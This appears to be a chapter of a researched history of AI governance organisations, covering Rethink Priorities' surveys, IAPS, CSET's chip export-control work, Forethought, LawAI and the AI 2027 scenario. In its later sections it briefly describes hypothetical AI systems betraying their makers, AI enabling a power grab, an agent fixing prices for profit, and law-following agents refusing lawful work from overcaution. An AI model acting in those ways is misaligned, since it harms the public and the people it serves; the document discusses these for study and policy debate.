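Rethink Priorities, a California charity founded by Peter Wildeford and Marcus Davis in 2018, advises donors choosing between causes such as AI safety, malaria and the welfare of farmed animals. It does some research on commission and some on its own initiative, much of it for people who decide where money goes. *How Rethink Priorities' Research could inform your grantmaking* (Greig, Wildeford and Davis, 2023) lists Open Philanthropy, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, among the organisations the charity has advised.

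This advice can be very specific. Rethink Priorities' *GHD Impact Update* describes a review of evidence that drew partly on the organisation's own research. The review made GiveWell more confident that it might be overstating the number of lives its programmes save by only 10%. An error of that size can affect a donor's choice. If a charity claims to save 110 lives for $550,000, each life appears to cost $5,000. If the true number is 100, each life costs $5,500, and a donor should prefer another charity that can save a life for $5,200, but not one that needs $7,000.

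AI was at first a small part of Rethink Priorities' work. In 2020 its 16 staff spent 72% of their time on animal welfare and 8% on longtermism, though it set up a dedicated longtermism team that year. Over roughly its first five years it spent about $14 million and used 150 to 160 person-years of work, or about $90,000 per person-year. Outside collaborators did more than a third of that work. It has since grown a good deal, and Grantable's *Rethink Priorities*, a summary of US tax filings, records $42.5 million in grants to it between 2020 and 2024.

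### The survey on intermediate goals

By autumn 2022 Rethink Priorities had an AI governance and strategy team, which Open Philanthropy commissioned to ask specialists what the field should aim for. Räuker and Aird (2023) report in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* that they invited 229 people they had reason to think were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and that 107 responded between October and November 2022.

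An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce the risk of AI accidents" but less specific than a particular project. Räuker and Aird give two examples from global health, developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines and improving literacy in sub-Saharan Africa. They listed 53 such goals for AI and asked respondents how they would feel about funding going to each. They also asked for:

- other goals that belonged on the list
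- the respondent's "theory of victory", a main plan for how humanity could develop transformative AI with lasting good results
- the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI
- the date when transformative AI would arrive.

The extra questions help explain the ratings. For example, someone whose plan is an international halt to large training runs has a strong reason to want ways of detecting them, while someone who hopes one careful company will stay ahead may care more about protecting that company's models from theft. Two people with the same plan can also disagree because one expects transformative AI in five years and the other in thirty.

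Räuker and Aird left the ratings out of their public announcement and put them in a folder that readers had to ask to see, with rules about sharing its contents. Aird approved every request, generally within 24 hours. In July 2023 he opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because he had changed his mind about the risks and benefits and because so many people had asked for access. The sharing rules stayed in place, and they make it harder to debate in public which goals the respondents agreed on and which divided them. This weakens a survey meant to give the whole field more strategic clarity.

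Oliver Guest, a researcher on the same team, did comment publicly on the results. In *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* (Guest, 2023), he wrote that many of the measures people were excited about seemed hard to carry out quickly. This worried him because governments and companies might accept strong measures only after a scare, such as an AI system causing a serious accident, and by then AI might be close to causing a much worse one. A measure that takes years to prepare would come too late unless somebody had started on it before the scare.

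The survey's timing also limits it. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, just as the responses had come in, and politicians soon became much more interested in AI. Rethink Priorities later acknowledged that readers might notice odd omissions for this reason, but still considered the list a good second introduction to the field.

### What a sample from one network can show

A little under half of those invited replied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 86 of the 107 respondents supported a goal, or about 80%. Support among everyone invited would be 38% if all 122 people who did not reply opposed it, and 91% if they all favoured it. The true figure is probably much nearer to 80% than to either extreme, but the answers alone are not enough to confirm this.

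The larger problem was who received an invitation, and a perfect response rate would not have solved it. Readers commenting on *Survey of AI safety*, about a different survey of AI safety leaders, explained how this distorts answers. People who expect very powerful AI to be far away have less reason to make a career of AI safety, so they are less likely to become leaders in it. Many people who worry about AI's present harms call themselves AI ethicists and would not attend a summit on existential security. A survey of people already working on longtermist AI governance will therefore tend to give higher estimates of the danger, and earlier dates for very powerful AI, than a survey of AI experts in general.

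There is also a statistical reason not to treat 107 answers as 107 separate pieces of evidence. People in a small field read the same papers and often work for the same organisations, so they can make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ, the average of n answers is about as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With n = 107 and ρ = 0.2, which is again an invented figure, this gives 4.8. The survey would be worth about five independent opinions, and inviting thousands more people from the same network would not raise the number above five.

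These problems matter most when someone uses the survey as evidence about the world, such as the probability of catastrophe, and much less when they use it to find out what the field thinks. If people who share most of their assumptions still disagree about a goal, the disagreement is probably real, and a funder should look into it before spending much on the goal. The survey also collected ideas in one place, and one reader said the list had made them appreciate how many different things there were to do.

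Agreement is harder to interpret, because neither Räuker and Aird's survey nor a similar one from GovAI made respondents give up one thing they wanted to get another. For the GovAI survey, reported in *New Survey* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, academia and civil society, and 51 replied. They overwhelmingly supported practices such as assessing a model's risks before releasing it and letting outsiders audit it. This sample was more varied, since it included people from the companies that would have to do the work, but supporting a precaution in a questionnaire is easy. Räuker and Aird asked about funding, which brings costs to mind, but their respondents could still welcome money for all 53 goals.

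Someone could also object that, to find good goals, researchers shouldn't rely on opinion but should start from the outcome they want, work backwards to what could prevent it, and test each proposed goal against the strongest criticism they can find. That would be a better way to discover a goal that nobody has thought of. But it takes a long time, and a survey can show which existing goals most need this analysis.

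### From team to think tank

Rethink Priorities launched the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in 2023 and presents it as a think tank with its own mission of reducing the risks of developing and deploying advanced AI. According to *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, published by IAPS, the institute does both long research projects and quick briefings for decision-makers. It also tries to bring more people into the field and ran an AI policy fellowship in 2025.

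IAPS is not legally separate from Rethink Priorities, which was still its fiscal sponsor in April 2026. At that time, Rethink Priorities' operations department handled IAPS's administrative work, and IAPS answered to Rethink Priorities' board of directors. IAPS has its own name, website and programme, and Open Philanthropy has funded it directly, including $2.9 million in one grant and a further $828,049 recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support April 2024*. But unlike GovAI, IAPS has not set up its own legal entities, which saves it the cost of a larger operations team. This also makes the board of a charity known for research on animals and global health responsible for what IAPS tells governments.

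IAPS at first divided its work into AI policy and standards, the governance of computing power, and international governance with a focus on China. Its more recent description in *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI* gives more prominence to national security and geopolitics. One of its featured reports proposes a plan for dealing with foreign customers who get around export controls by using advanced American chips remotely through cloud companies. Another is about directing automated research towards safety and security.

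Guest and Wildeford went on to write for IAPS. With two colleagues, they returned to the survey's question about theories of victory, which they now call "strategic visions". Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues argue in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance* that without such a vision, nobody can say which policies to pursue. They consider three dangers that were also on Dafoe's 2018 list: misaligned AI, war and the concentration of power. These dangers can require opposite measures. For example, merging the leading AI projects into one might give its staff time to be careful, but it would also give a few people a great deal of power.

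### Ranking 105 areas of research

In 2025 IAPS researchers used another expert survey to help decide which technical work on AI deserves funding. Many people want AI systems to be more reliable and secure, but nobody knows which kinds of research would reduce the risk most for each additional dollar.

The researchers divided the subject into 105 areas and asked 53 experts from universities, industry and civil society to rate areas from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. Importance meant how likely work in the area was to reduce harm from AI significantly, and tractability meant whether $10 million could produce significant progress. The experts were encouraged to rate only the areas they knew well.

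Both ratings are necessary because an important problem may be a poor use of the next $10 million. Suppose area A scores 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, while area B scores 4 for both. If a funder multiplies the scores, A gets 5 and B gets 16. A may still be worth pursuing, but it might need a much larger sum, or a new idea that money cannot reliably buy.

Several of the highest-ranked areas involve testing models, for instance for signs of deception or the ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. The natural recommendation is to fund the highest-ranked work first. Because the experts had a specific sum in mind, a research agency can apply the results more directly than a general statement that testing matters.

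The exact order is less reliable than the broad pattern. If each expert had rated 20 areas, each area would have received only about ten ratings on average. One expert changing a 2 to a 5 would then raise an area's average by 0.3, which could move it past many others with similar scores. Letting experts choose familiar areas makes their ratings better informed, but people may also think highly of the research they have chosen to do. If specialists in one area are more enthusiastic than specialists in another, the ranking will partly reflect that difference.

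### The AI work that stayed

Rethink Priorities continued to study public opinion on AI. In April 2023 it polled American adults about AI regulation, a pause on some AI research, the risk of extinction and whether AI would do more harm than good. It weighted the answers of 2,444 people to match the US population. The poll therefore provides some evidence about Americans in general, unlike the survey of 107 specialists, but most respondents had probably never thought about how a pause would work.

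Rethink Priorities has also studied whether AI systems could be conscious. As in its older work on animals, researchers have to judge from indirect evidence whether something very different from a human can suffer. The answer could change how a donor divides money between causes.

AI policy no longer seems central to the services Rethink Priorities sells. In 2024 Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities General Support 2024* said the organisation's programmes included animal welfare, global health and development, worldview investigations (which look at how moral and other basic assumptions affect priorities), surveys and existential security, and listed IAPS separately. By May 2026 Rethink Priorities' *Nonprofit Organizations and Foundations* offered foundations help with global health, animal welfare, climate change and development, and did not mention AI.

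### Advising donors and advising governments

A donor who hires Rethink Priorities has usually accepted the aim of doing as much good as possible with the money. Rethink Priorities can compare very different projects on one scale, and the donor can act on the result alone. A finding that makes one option look only 10% worse is useful if two options are close. If the advice is wrong, the donor can usually spend next year's money differently.

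Officials have less freedom. Suppose researchers convince an American official that it is dangerous to let foreign companies rent large numbers of advanced chips. The official still has to know which law gives the government power to act, which agency would use it and how cloud companies could verify their customers' identities. If the rules drive those customers to a provider in another country, the government may no longer be able to track them. It also has to answer to companies that would lose business and did not agree to the rules. Much of a good policy analysis therefore deals with matters that a comparison of causes can leave out.

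IAPS offers quick briefings as well as long reports because policymakers can face tighter deadlines than donors. Rethink Priorities can tell a donor that it needs another six months to settle a question, but a congressional office preparing for a hearing next week will use whatever information it has.

The tone has changed since 2023, when Guest wrote openly about existential catastrophe and "extreme measures", meaning steps, such as national regulation or international agreements, that would seem very costly before people recognised the danger. He warned that he had written the post quickly and listed many points he was unsure about. IAPS now promises to help policymakers and industry leaders "protect innovation while navigating high-magnitude risks and opportunities". It also calls itself nonpartisan, which matters much more to officials who have to work with both parties than to donors.

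*Strategic Visions in AI Governance* openly discusses the possibility of an AI takeover, so the new language does not prove that the researchers have changed their minds. Few officials are responsible for preventing existential catastrophe, so a think tank has to describe the problem to them in other terms. But as at GovAI, writing for officials can narrow the choice of subjects, because people in Washington will more readily read a proposal about cloud computing than one about whether anyone should build superintelligent AI. The older method had the advantage that researchers could conclude that a whole subject was a poor use of money. A team that exists to advise on AI policy has little reason to conclude that about its own work.

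## CSET: security analysis for the US government

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) focused on national security from the start, whereas IAPS moved towards it over several years. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch CSET. The university put the centre in its Walsh School of Foreign Service, according to Campus Technology's *Georgetown Announces AI-Focused Center* (2019). Dataversity quoted a press release that called it the largest centre in the United States for AI and policy.

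CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research organisation of the US intelligence agencies. Open Philanthropy asked people in defence, intelligence and policymaking about him and concluded that they found him credible. It also believed he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money, since he had worked in global health for many years.

Open Philanthropy gave its reasons for funding CSET in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It agreed with the former navy secretary Richard Danzig, who argued in *Technology Roulette* that American security officials often care too much about technological superiority. A country with the best AI can still have an accident with it, or frighten a rival into striking first. Open Philanthropy feared that pursuing only superiority would make both dangers worse. It expected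 governments to start making large decisions about AI and wanted officials to have advisers who took these risks seriously.

Open Philanthropy also listed ways the grant could fail. People might know too little about advanced AI to give useful advice. By linking AI to security, CSET might provoke regulation too early. And if Matheny left, the foundation would have to reconsider its support. He left for the White House in 2021, but the foundation made another large grant that August.

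### How the plan differed from Oxford's

Matheny started with the agencies he wanted to advise, whereas FHI's researchers had picked questions that other academics neglected and hoped that a field would form around them. He hired people who had worked for those agencies. William Hannas had been a senior CIA analyst of Chinese science and technology. Dewey Murdick had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security, and Michael Sulmeyer had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon. Helen Toner connected CSET to the older groups, having come from Open Philanthropy and studied Chinese AI in Beijing as an affiliate of the Oxford programme that became GovAI.

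CSET planned to write briefs with practical options and to prepare its staff and students for important policy jobs. A think tank with that second aim can count losing good analysts to government as a success, although it then has to replace them.

CSET also employs people to build datasets. In July 2026, CSET's *Our Team* page listed 49 staff and seven non-resident fellows and affiliates. Eleven of the staff worked in data science or software, and another managed translations. The data team publishes tools that map scientific research around the world, the chip supply chain, and where the United States trains and needs AI workers. In *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, Toner said other Washington think tanks were also doing more of this work, including translation.

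In a recent project, CSET's researchers examined nearly 3,000 contract awards to find out who sells AI-related goods and services to the Chinese military. They found newer commercial vendors as well as the traditional state-owned contractors. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) says the results informed congressional oversight of chip exports to China. Contracts are better evidence of what an army wants than speeches are, but published contracts leave out secret purchases.

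### Khan's search for a chokepoint

CSET's best-known research began with a brief by Saif Khan, a research fellow with an education in physics and a background in intellectual property law. *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019) examines where the United States and its allies could limit China's ability to make AI chips. Khan divided the industry into eight sectors, from basic research to distribution, and looked for one that China depended on and could not soon replace.

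He found it in the machines that chip factories use. Six American, Japanese and Dutch companies had 78% of the world market. But a large market share does not by itself give a company or its government much control, because customers may be able to buy similar machines elsewhere. The American firm Applied Materials had the largest share, 18.8%. The Dutch firm ASML had 17.6%, but it was the only company making extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuits onto silicon and cost more than $100 million each.

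The next best machines, immersion lithography machines, came only from ASML and Nikon. Nikon, a Japanese company, had about 2% of the equipment market, but any plan to cut off China needed Japan's cooperation because Chinese factories could have bought from Nikon if ASML refused them. Khan and Flynn (2020) concluded in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* that China could build and keep advanced factories only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands continued to sell it equipment.

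Lithography has other advantages as a point of control. The machines fill rooms, break easily and usually need the maker's help to install, so they are hard to smuggle. A factory that cannot get lithography machines has no use for the other equipment on the same production line. Chip design software was harder to control because Chinese designers could pirate it, even though American firms had 96% of the market.

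A control also needs a cut-off. Chipmakers label each generation of their technology with a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) compared four possible cut-offs.

| Block equipment for chips at or below | Cost of the chips China could still make, compared with 5 nm chips | Chinese equipment market affected in 2021 (projected) | Khan's assessment |
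|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 25 times | $9.6 billion | Moderately effective in the near term |
| 28 nm | 13 times | $7.5 billion | Highly effective in at least the near term |
| 16 nm | 5 times | $1.1 billion | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm | less than 2 times | $0 | Effective for longest, but with little impact |

The strictest cut-off would cost equipment makers the most sales, and China already had many factories in that range. The loosest, 5 nm, would cost them no sales but would change little, because China had no 5 nm factories. Khan thought a cut-off of 28 or 16 nm would be more sustainable.

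Khan also proposed research grants to compensate machine makers for the profit they lost on blocked sales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine sells for $100 million and costs $55 million to make. If the government blocks the sale, the maker loses $45 million, which a grant of the same size would replace. Khan hoped the grants would help persuade allies to take part. He expected the grants to be temporary, because new factories in other countries would eventually buy the machines that Chinese factories could not.

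The analysis is stronger on the present than on the future. Readers can check how many companies sell a type of machine, but Khan's forecast that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade rested on preliminary work and conversations with experts. He thought the main obstacle was know-how that engineers gain only through practice, and admitted that nobody knew how long China would need to acquire it if it made a concerted effort.

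Khan wanted to keep selling ordinary chips to China for civilian use, but to deny them to the army, supercomputing centres and human-rights abusers. Chinese companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while the Chinese state was subsidising the domestic industry by about $15 billion a year. Those sales supported American firms, and Washington would have some influence over how China used chips as long as China had to import them. Khan warned that a broad ban could do the US industry severe and irreparable harm.

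### From the briefs to the rule of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, announced new restrictions on advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment. The rule resembles Khan's advice in several ways but differs on two points he considered important.

| Khan's advice in 2021 | The rule of October 2022 |
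|---|---|
| Block equipment, above all EUV and immersion lithography machines, jointly with allies | Restricted equipment by American regulation, but left a gap for immersion machines |
| Prevent foreign firms from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese factories | Restricted Americans from supporting certain Chinese chip factories |
| Deny chips to supercomputing centres | Restricted exports for supercomputers |
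| If cooperation fails, sparingly control chips that foreign factories make with American tools | Added new controls of this kind |
| Keep selling chips for civilian uses | Required a licence to send certain advanced chips to China |

The ban on supporting Chinese factories took effect on 12 October, five days after the equipment restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The controls on foreign-made goods (National Law Review, 2022) apply American law to products that never pass through the United States. They work because advanced factories everywhere need American machines.

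US policy departed most from CSET's advice on AI chips. CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* had called them "not yet a promising target" and advised governments to control chipmaking equipment first, because restricting chips would give China a reason to build its own factories while it could still buy the machines. In 2022 the US government restricted chips and equipment at the same time, but did not close the gap for immersion lithography machines.

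People from CSET also worked in government, including Ben Buchanan, a founding fellow who joined the White House in 2021. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* describes a small team there that acted on export controls before most people understood why computing power mattered. Buchanan says he became convinced of its importance between 2018 and 2020, as researchers showed how predictably AI improved with more computation, but he could not yet prove it when he took office.

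Khan spent a couple of years at the National Security Council and also worked at the Commerce Department, including in 2023. In an October 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *The Case for DUV Controls*, the host credits him with helping to bring about today's export controls. Khan says officials spend their days on emergencies, so they have little to offer unless they worked out the details beforehand. In its early years, CSET had time to keep ideas "on the shelf" until officials wanted them. This is a plausible account of how research becomes policy, but it comes from two people who admire the process, and it does not show who wrote which part of the October 2022 rule.

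The idea of restricting chipmaking equipment is also older than CSET. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* traces it to the Cold War and to a 1996 international agreement. When Khan wrote his first brief, the United States already required licences for advanced lithography machines but often granted them, so he asked for a presumption of denial. The first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block sales of EUV machines to China in 2019, and in 2020 it used controls on foreign-made chips to cut off the Chinese technology company Huawei from TSMC. The US government had tested two of the main tools before Khan published his full set of options.

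CSET probably influenced the design of US controls on Chinese chipmaking more than the decision to impose them. Its briefs gave officials a map of the suppliers and a list of options with their likely costs.

### Whether the controls have worked

The 2022 rule initially allowed slightly slower chips, which Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sold to Chinese customers. American officials later judged these chips nearly as good for training AI models. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington (CSIS, 2025) describes major updates in October 2023, December 2024 and January 2025 but concludes that the original controls missed some of their goals.

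The best evidence for the controls is how few chips China can make. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that China still has no access to EUV machines. Huawei's output is a small fraction of what the United States and its partners produce, so Chinese AI companies lack the computing power to offer their models to users worldwide. But Huawei and SMIC, its main chipmaker, have been buying immersion machines, which Khan wanted to block in 2019. Governments chose not to block them, so these purchases do not refute his analysis.

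There is less agreement about AI itself. In July 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) expected the gap between American and Chinese AI to widen as the controls took effect. In October 2026 Khan said that people often put the American lead at about eight months, and that nobody understood well why it was that size. American companies may be training larger models, or Chinese companies may be catching up by training on the answers of American models.

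An eight-month lead cannot show whether the controls work unless we know what the lead would have been without them. If it would have been two months, the controls have added six, but if it would have been eight anyway, they have added nothing. The same problem affects the common claim that each impressive Chinese model proves the controls have failed.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues against the controls. In May 2025, ITIF (2025) argued that they had accelerated China's efforts to catch up. It objected most to new restrictions on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. The restrictions cost Nvidia $5.5 billion. ITIF said American firms need foreign sales to pay for their next products.

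Khan had made a similar argument against broad chip bans in 2021, so ITIF's criticism applies more to the choice to restrict chips than to his plan for equipment. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* partly answers the criticism as it applies to equipment. Tesla brought its technology to Shanghai freely, and according to a Chinese state-run newspaper, more than 95% of the parts for its factory there now come from local supply chains. China can therefore build up its own suppliers even without export controls. CSIS thinks Chinese makers of chip equipment have done less well than its carmakers mainly because the equipment is far more complex. If that is right, the controls are less responsible for both China's progress and its delays.

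Hanna Dohmen, an analyst at CSET, told CNBC in November 2025 that China "still lags significantly" in chipmaking because of the restrictions on equipment. Khan has left government to start the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a new think tank whose staff include Amelia Michael, formerly of GovAI. Its first major report projects that if sales of chipmaking tools to China stopped now, China could be making about one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. The forecast covers about a decade, comes from an advocate of the policy, and assumes that China will fail to develop the tools itself, which was the question Khan was least certain about in 2019.

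### A security think tank with a longtermist funder

Toner, who served on OpenAI's board, succeeded Murdick as head of CSET on an interim basis on 2 September 2025. She still had the interim title when she testified to a Senate committee in April 2026, according to CSET, but by late July the staff page listed her as executive director. Cara LaPointe became director of analysis in autumn 2025. CSET set up an advisory board that October. Its members include Alan Estevez, who was the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls when the 2022 rule came out.

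Grants give a rough idea of the budget. Open Philanthropy's three awards between 2019 and August 2021 total about $102 million. An article on CSET's website puts the last award at $42 million instead of $38.9 million, and says it would fund the centre through 2025. Spread evenly over seven years, $102 million is about $14.6 million a year. Other donors have given much less. In March 2022 the Hewlett Foundation granted Georgetown University $3 million over three years for research on AI and cybersecurity, and in October 2024 it added $275,000 for general work.

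Most of CSET's work is security analysis with no obvious link to longtermism. In 2025 its staff wrote about cybersecurity jobs, biological threats and Chinese technology transfer, and appeared in a documentary about American dependence on SpaceX. Toner says CSET has no house view, so its researchers can disagree with one another.

Some of its research is much closer to the concerns of GovAI and FHI. In his 2021 paper, Khan proposed that the United States and its allies record who buys advanced AI chips and how many. They could then restrict buyers whose unsafe work might start a race in which everyone neglects safety. Sastry and colleagues described a similar chip register three years later. In summer 2025, CSET held a private workshop on what happens when AI automates AI research, a subject that policymakers had hardly discussed. The participants disagreed strongly about the likely effects,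 and CSET tried to identify further evidence that would help settle the matter.

CSET's most influential work is somewhat at odds with the reasons for its first grant. Open Philanthropy wanted to make officials less preoccupied with technological superiority, but Khan's research showed them how to preserve it. He argued that control over chips could prevent arms races and dangerous uses of AI. But China could see the loss of its chip supply as a hostile act and race harder. In spring 2025 CSET held its first annual symposium, called "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". Its priorities for 2026 include helping the United States use AI for national security, but also more work on the security and governance of the most advanced AI systems.

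## Later groups: Forethought, LawAI, the AI Futures Project and others

FHI's members could study forecasting, ethics, machine intelligence and international politics in one institute. Separate organisations now do most of this work. The AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios, AI Impacts surveys AI researchers, and the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) studies what the law should require of AI systems. Others work on international agreements, British policy or the security of AI companies. Some of these groups were founded before FHI closed, so they did not simply inherit its work, and its former staff dispersed well beyond these groups.

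Specialists usually know their subject better than FHI's generalists did. But a lawyer may base a rule on a forecast that its author has since abandoned, and no one is responsible for catching this. Of the newer groups, Forethought comes closest to FHI's breadth.

### Forethought and the intelligence explosion

Max Dalton, Tom Davidson, Amrit Sidhu-Brar and the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the Centre for Effective Altruism, started Forethought in mid-2024. Forethought took FHI as one of its models and wants to study questions that most politicians would find too strange to discuss, such as what rights to give digital beings. It plans to stay small and write for specialists, leaving others to persuade officials. Mia Taylor, formerly CLR's research director, is now a research fellow at Forethought, according to its *About us* page.

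Forethought's main argument in 2025 was that society should prepare for an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster. The founders thought AI might do most AI research within two to eight years. If that greatly speeds up technology, governments could face new weapons, automated armies and would-be dictators within a few years of one another. Making AI systems safe would solve only some of these problems. Laws and treaties take years to agree, so people would have to start on them beforehand.

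The argument depends heavily on whether better software leads to still better software without more chips. Davidson and Daniel Eth analysed this in 2025 using a number r, which is how many times software doubles in efficiency when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that software twice as efficient does twice as much research a day. If r = 1, efficiency keeps doubling at a steady rate. If r = 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, so if the first takes a year, ten doublings, or a roughly thousandfold improvement, take 3.3 years. If r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, and the same improvement takes about 53 years.

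The main objection is that researchers also need chips to test their ideas. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. This is hard to settle from past data, because the number of researchers and the supply of chips grew together. Davidson accepts that a lack of computing power might prevent a software explosion altogether. Preparation would still be useful in that case, but governments would have much longer to do it.

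Forethought has also warned that a small group could use AI to seize power. A person planning a coup has always needed soldiers and officials, who may refuse to take part. AI systems that obey only one leader would remove this obstacle. Forethought says on its website that it was one of the main influences on 80,000 Hours' decision to put extreme concentration of power second on its list of problems.

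### LawAI and law-following AI

LawAI's proposal for "law-following AI" is directly relevant to this danger. The idea is to design AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, to refuse illegal actions even when their owners order them. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter introduced the idea in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2025. Winter, who founded LawAI and teaches law at Cambridge, recommended it to the European Parliament that July.

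A company might tell an AI agent to raise its profits, and the agent might find that it could do so by fixing prices with a competitor. A human manager might refuse for fear of prison, but an agent has no such fear. The state can punish the company afterwards if it finds out, but that doesn't help when the person giving the orders controls the police and the courts. A law-following agent would refuse before any harm occurred.

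Winter thinks the law is a more legitimate guide for AI than values chosen by a company, because citizens can change the law through democratic politics and AI agents could then adjust their behaviour to match. But the fact that laws can be changed is also a weakness, because an agent that would resist a president who ignored the constitution might help one who had first changed it to suit himself. Agents would also have to predict how courts would interpret unclear laws, and deal with countries whose laws conflict. If developers make them too cautious, they will refuse a lot of lawful work.

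During a LawAI fellowship, the economist Henry Thompson modelled AI agents whose goals differ from ours. He found that ordinary constraints, such as budgets and government sanctions, could still make them behave normally. This works only while the agents are too weak to overcome the constraints, whereas an agent designed to follow the law should do so without them, if anyone can build one reliably.

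Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi have extended the proposal to treaties. If two countries used agents that obeyed a treaty, each might trust the other's promises more. This would help with the problem Clifton described at CLR, in which a growing power cannot bind itself to keep a promise. Each country would still need a way to check that its rival had not secretly retrained the agents.

LawAI is growing quickly, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Its core team rose from 20 to 28 during 2025, and it expected to grow by about half in 2026. Applications for its research fellowships rose from 638 in 2024 to 6,089 in 2025. The 2025 total appears to include a new winter fellowship, since the summer programme alone received 4,971, nearly eight times as many as the year before. Applying takes little effort, so these numbers are better evidence of interest in AI law than of LawAI's influence.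 LawAI spent $5.1 million in 2025, less than half of GovAI's budget.

### How the AI Futures Project built AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at CLR and OpenAI, leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain that automates coding, then AI research, and has superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. China steals one of its models along the way. In one of the story's two endings, the race continues and AI kills almost everyone. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

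Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander made it more readable. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page says that hundreds of people reviewed the text. The writers also drew on more than a dozen role-playing exercises. In the version of the exercise they now offer, 8 to 14 players spend four hours playing out what happens after April 2027, when an American company has an AI that codes better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The writers start the exercise there because it is the last point in the story that they consider close to a robust prediction.

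The dates in AI 2027 came mainly from Kokotajlo's judgement rather than from the team's timelines research. Lifland explains in AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's timeline roughly matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. They worked on the story alongside five research supplements, on computing power, timelines, the speed of takeoff (the move from automated coding to superintelligence), AI goals and security. By publication, the modelling had pushed Kokotajlo's median back to 2028. He still thought 2027 was the single most likely year, and the team kept the dates because changing them would have taken a long time without altering the story's lessons.

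Lifland defends writing in such detail, although it makes the whole story less likely to come true. If a scenario contains 20 independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only about 12%. But people can check a detailed forecast more easily than a vague one, which can seem correct whatever happens.

The team made this check itself in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction it estimated how fast the world was moving compared with the story, so that 50% would mean half as fast. These are some of the comparisons it made:

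| | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| When the leading company was worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, the team concluded that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, though this figure depends on the averaging method. Because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, the team first averaged within each category, which gave between 58% and 66%. A simple mean of all 15 is higher, at 75%, and the median is 84%.

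An error in one of its graphs also made one result ambiguous. The length of coding task that AI could complete was growing at 66% of the pace shown on the graph, but 104% of the pace implied by the underlying model.

In July 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead, raised the overall estimate from 65% to about 75% of the story's pace, with a range of 70–90% depending on what one counts. The rise does not by itself show that AI sped up, because the update dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, where progress had been slow. At 75% of the story's pace, AI would be able to replace a leading company's software engineers in mid-2027.

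The story's predictions about politics for mid-2026 were less accurate. The authors saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, as it does in the story, and a survey they used to track public attention to AI showed no increase. But their guess that Chinese models would be about six months behind looked roughly right.

The grades are useful evidence about timing but much weaker evidence about the story's most important claims. They cover 2025, before AI takes over research in the story, and nobody can yet grade the prediction that a superintelligent system will betray its makers. Multiplying the story's pace by 0.75 also assumes that the later steps will happen in the same order. Lifland has reason to be cautious about his own models. In 2025, one of them predicted a superhuman coder by December 2028, while he expected it in 2030, and he now thinks his own guess was better.

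### Groups working on agreements, security and expert opinion

The Oxford Martin School, which provided most of FHI's early funding, set up the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Its director, Robert Trager, is a political scientist who used to lead GovAI's work on international governance and now sits on LawAI's board. At the initiative, computer scientists and social scientists work together on problems such as how countries could check whether a rival is keeping an agreement on AI. The initiative fills part of the gap that FHI and GovAI left in Oxford.

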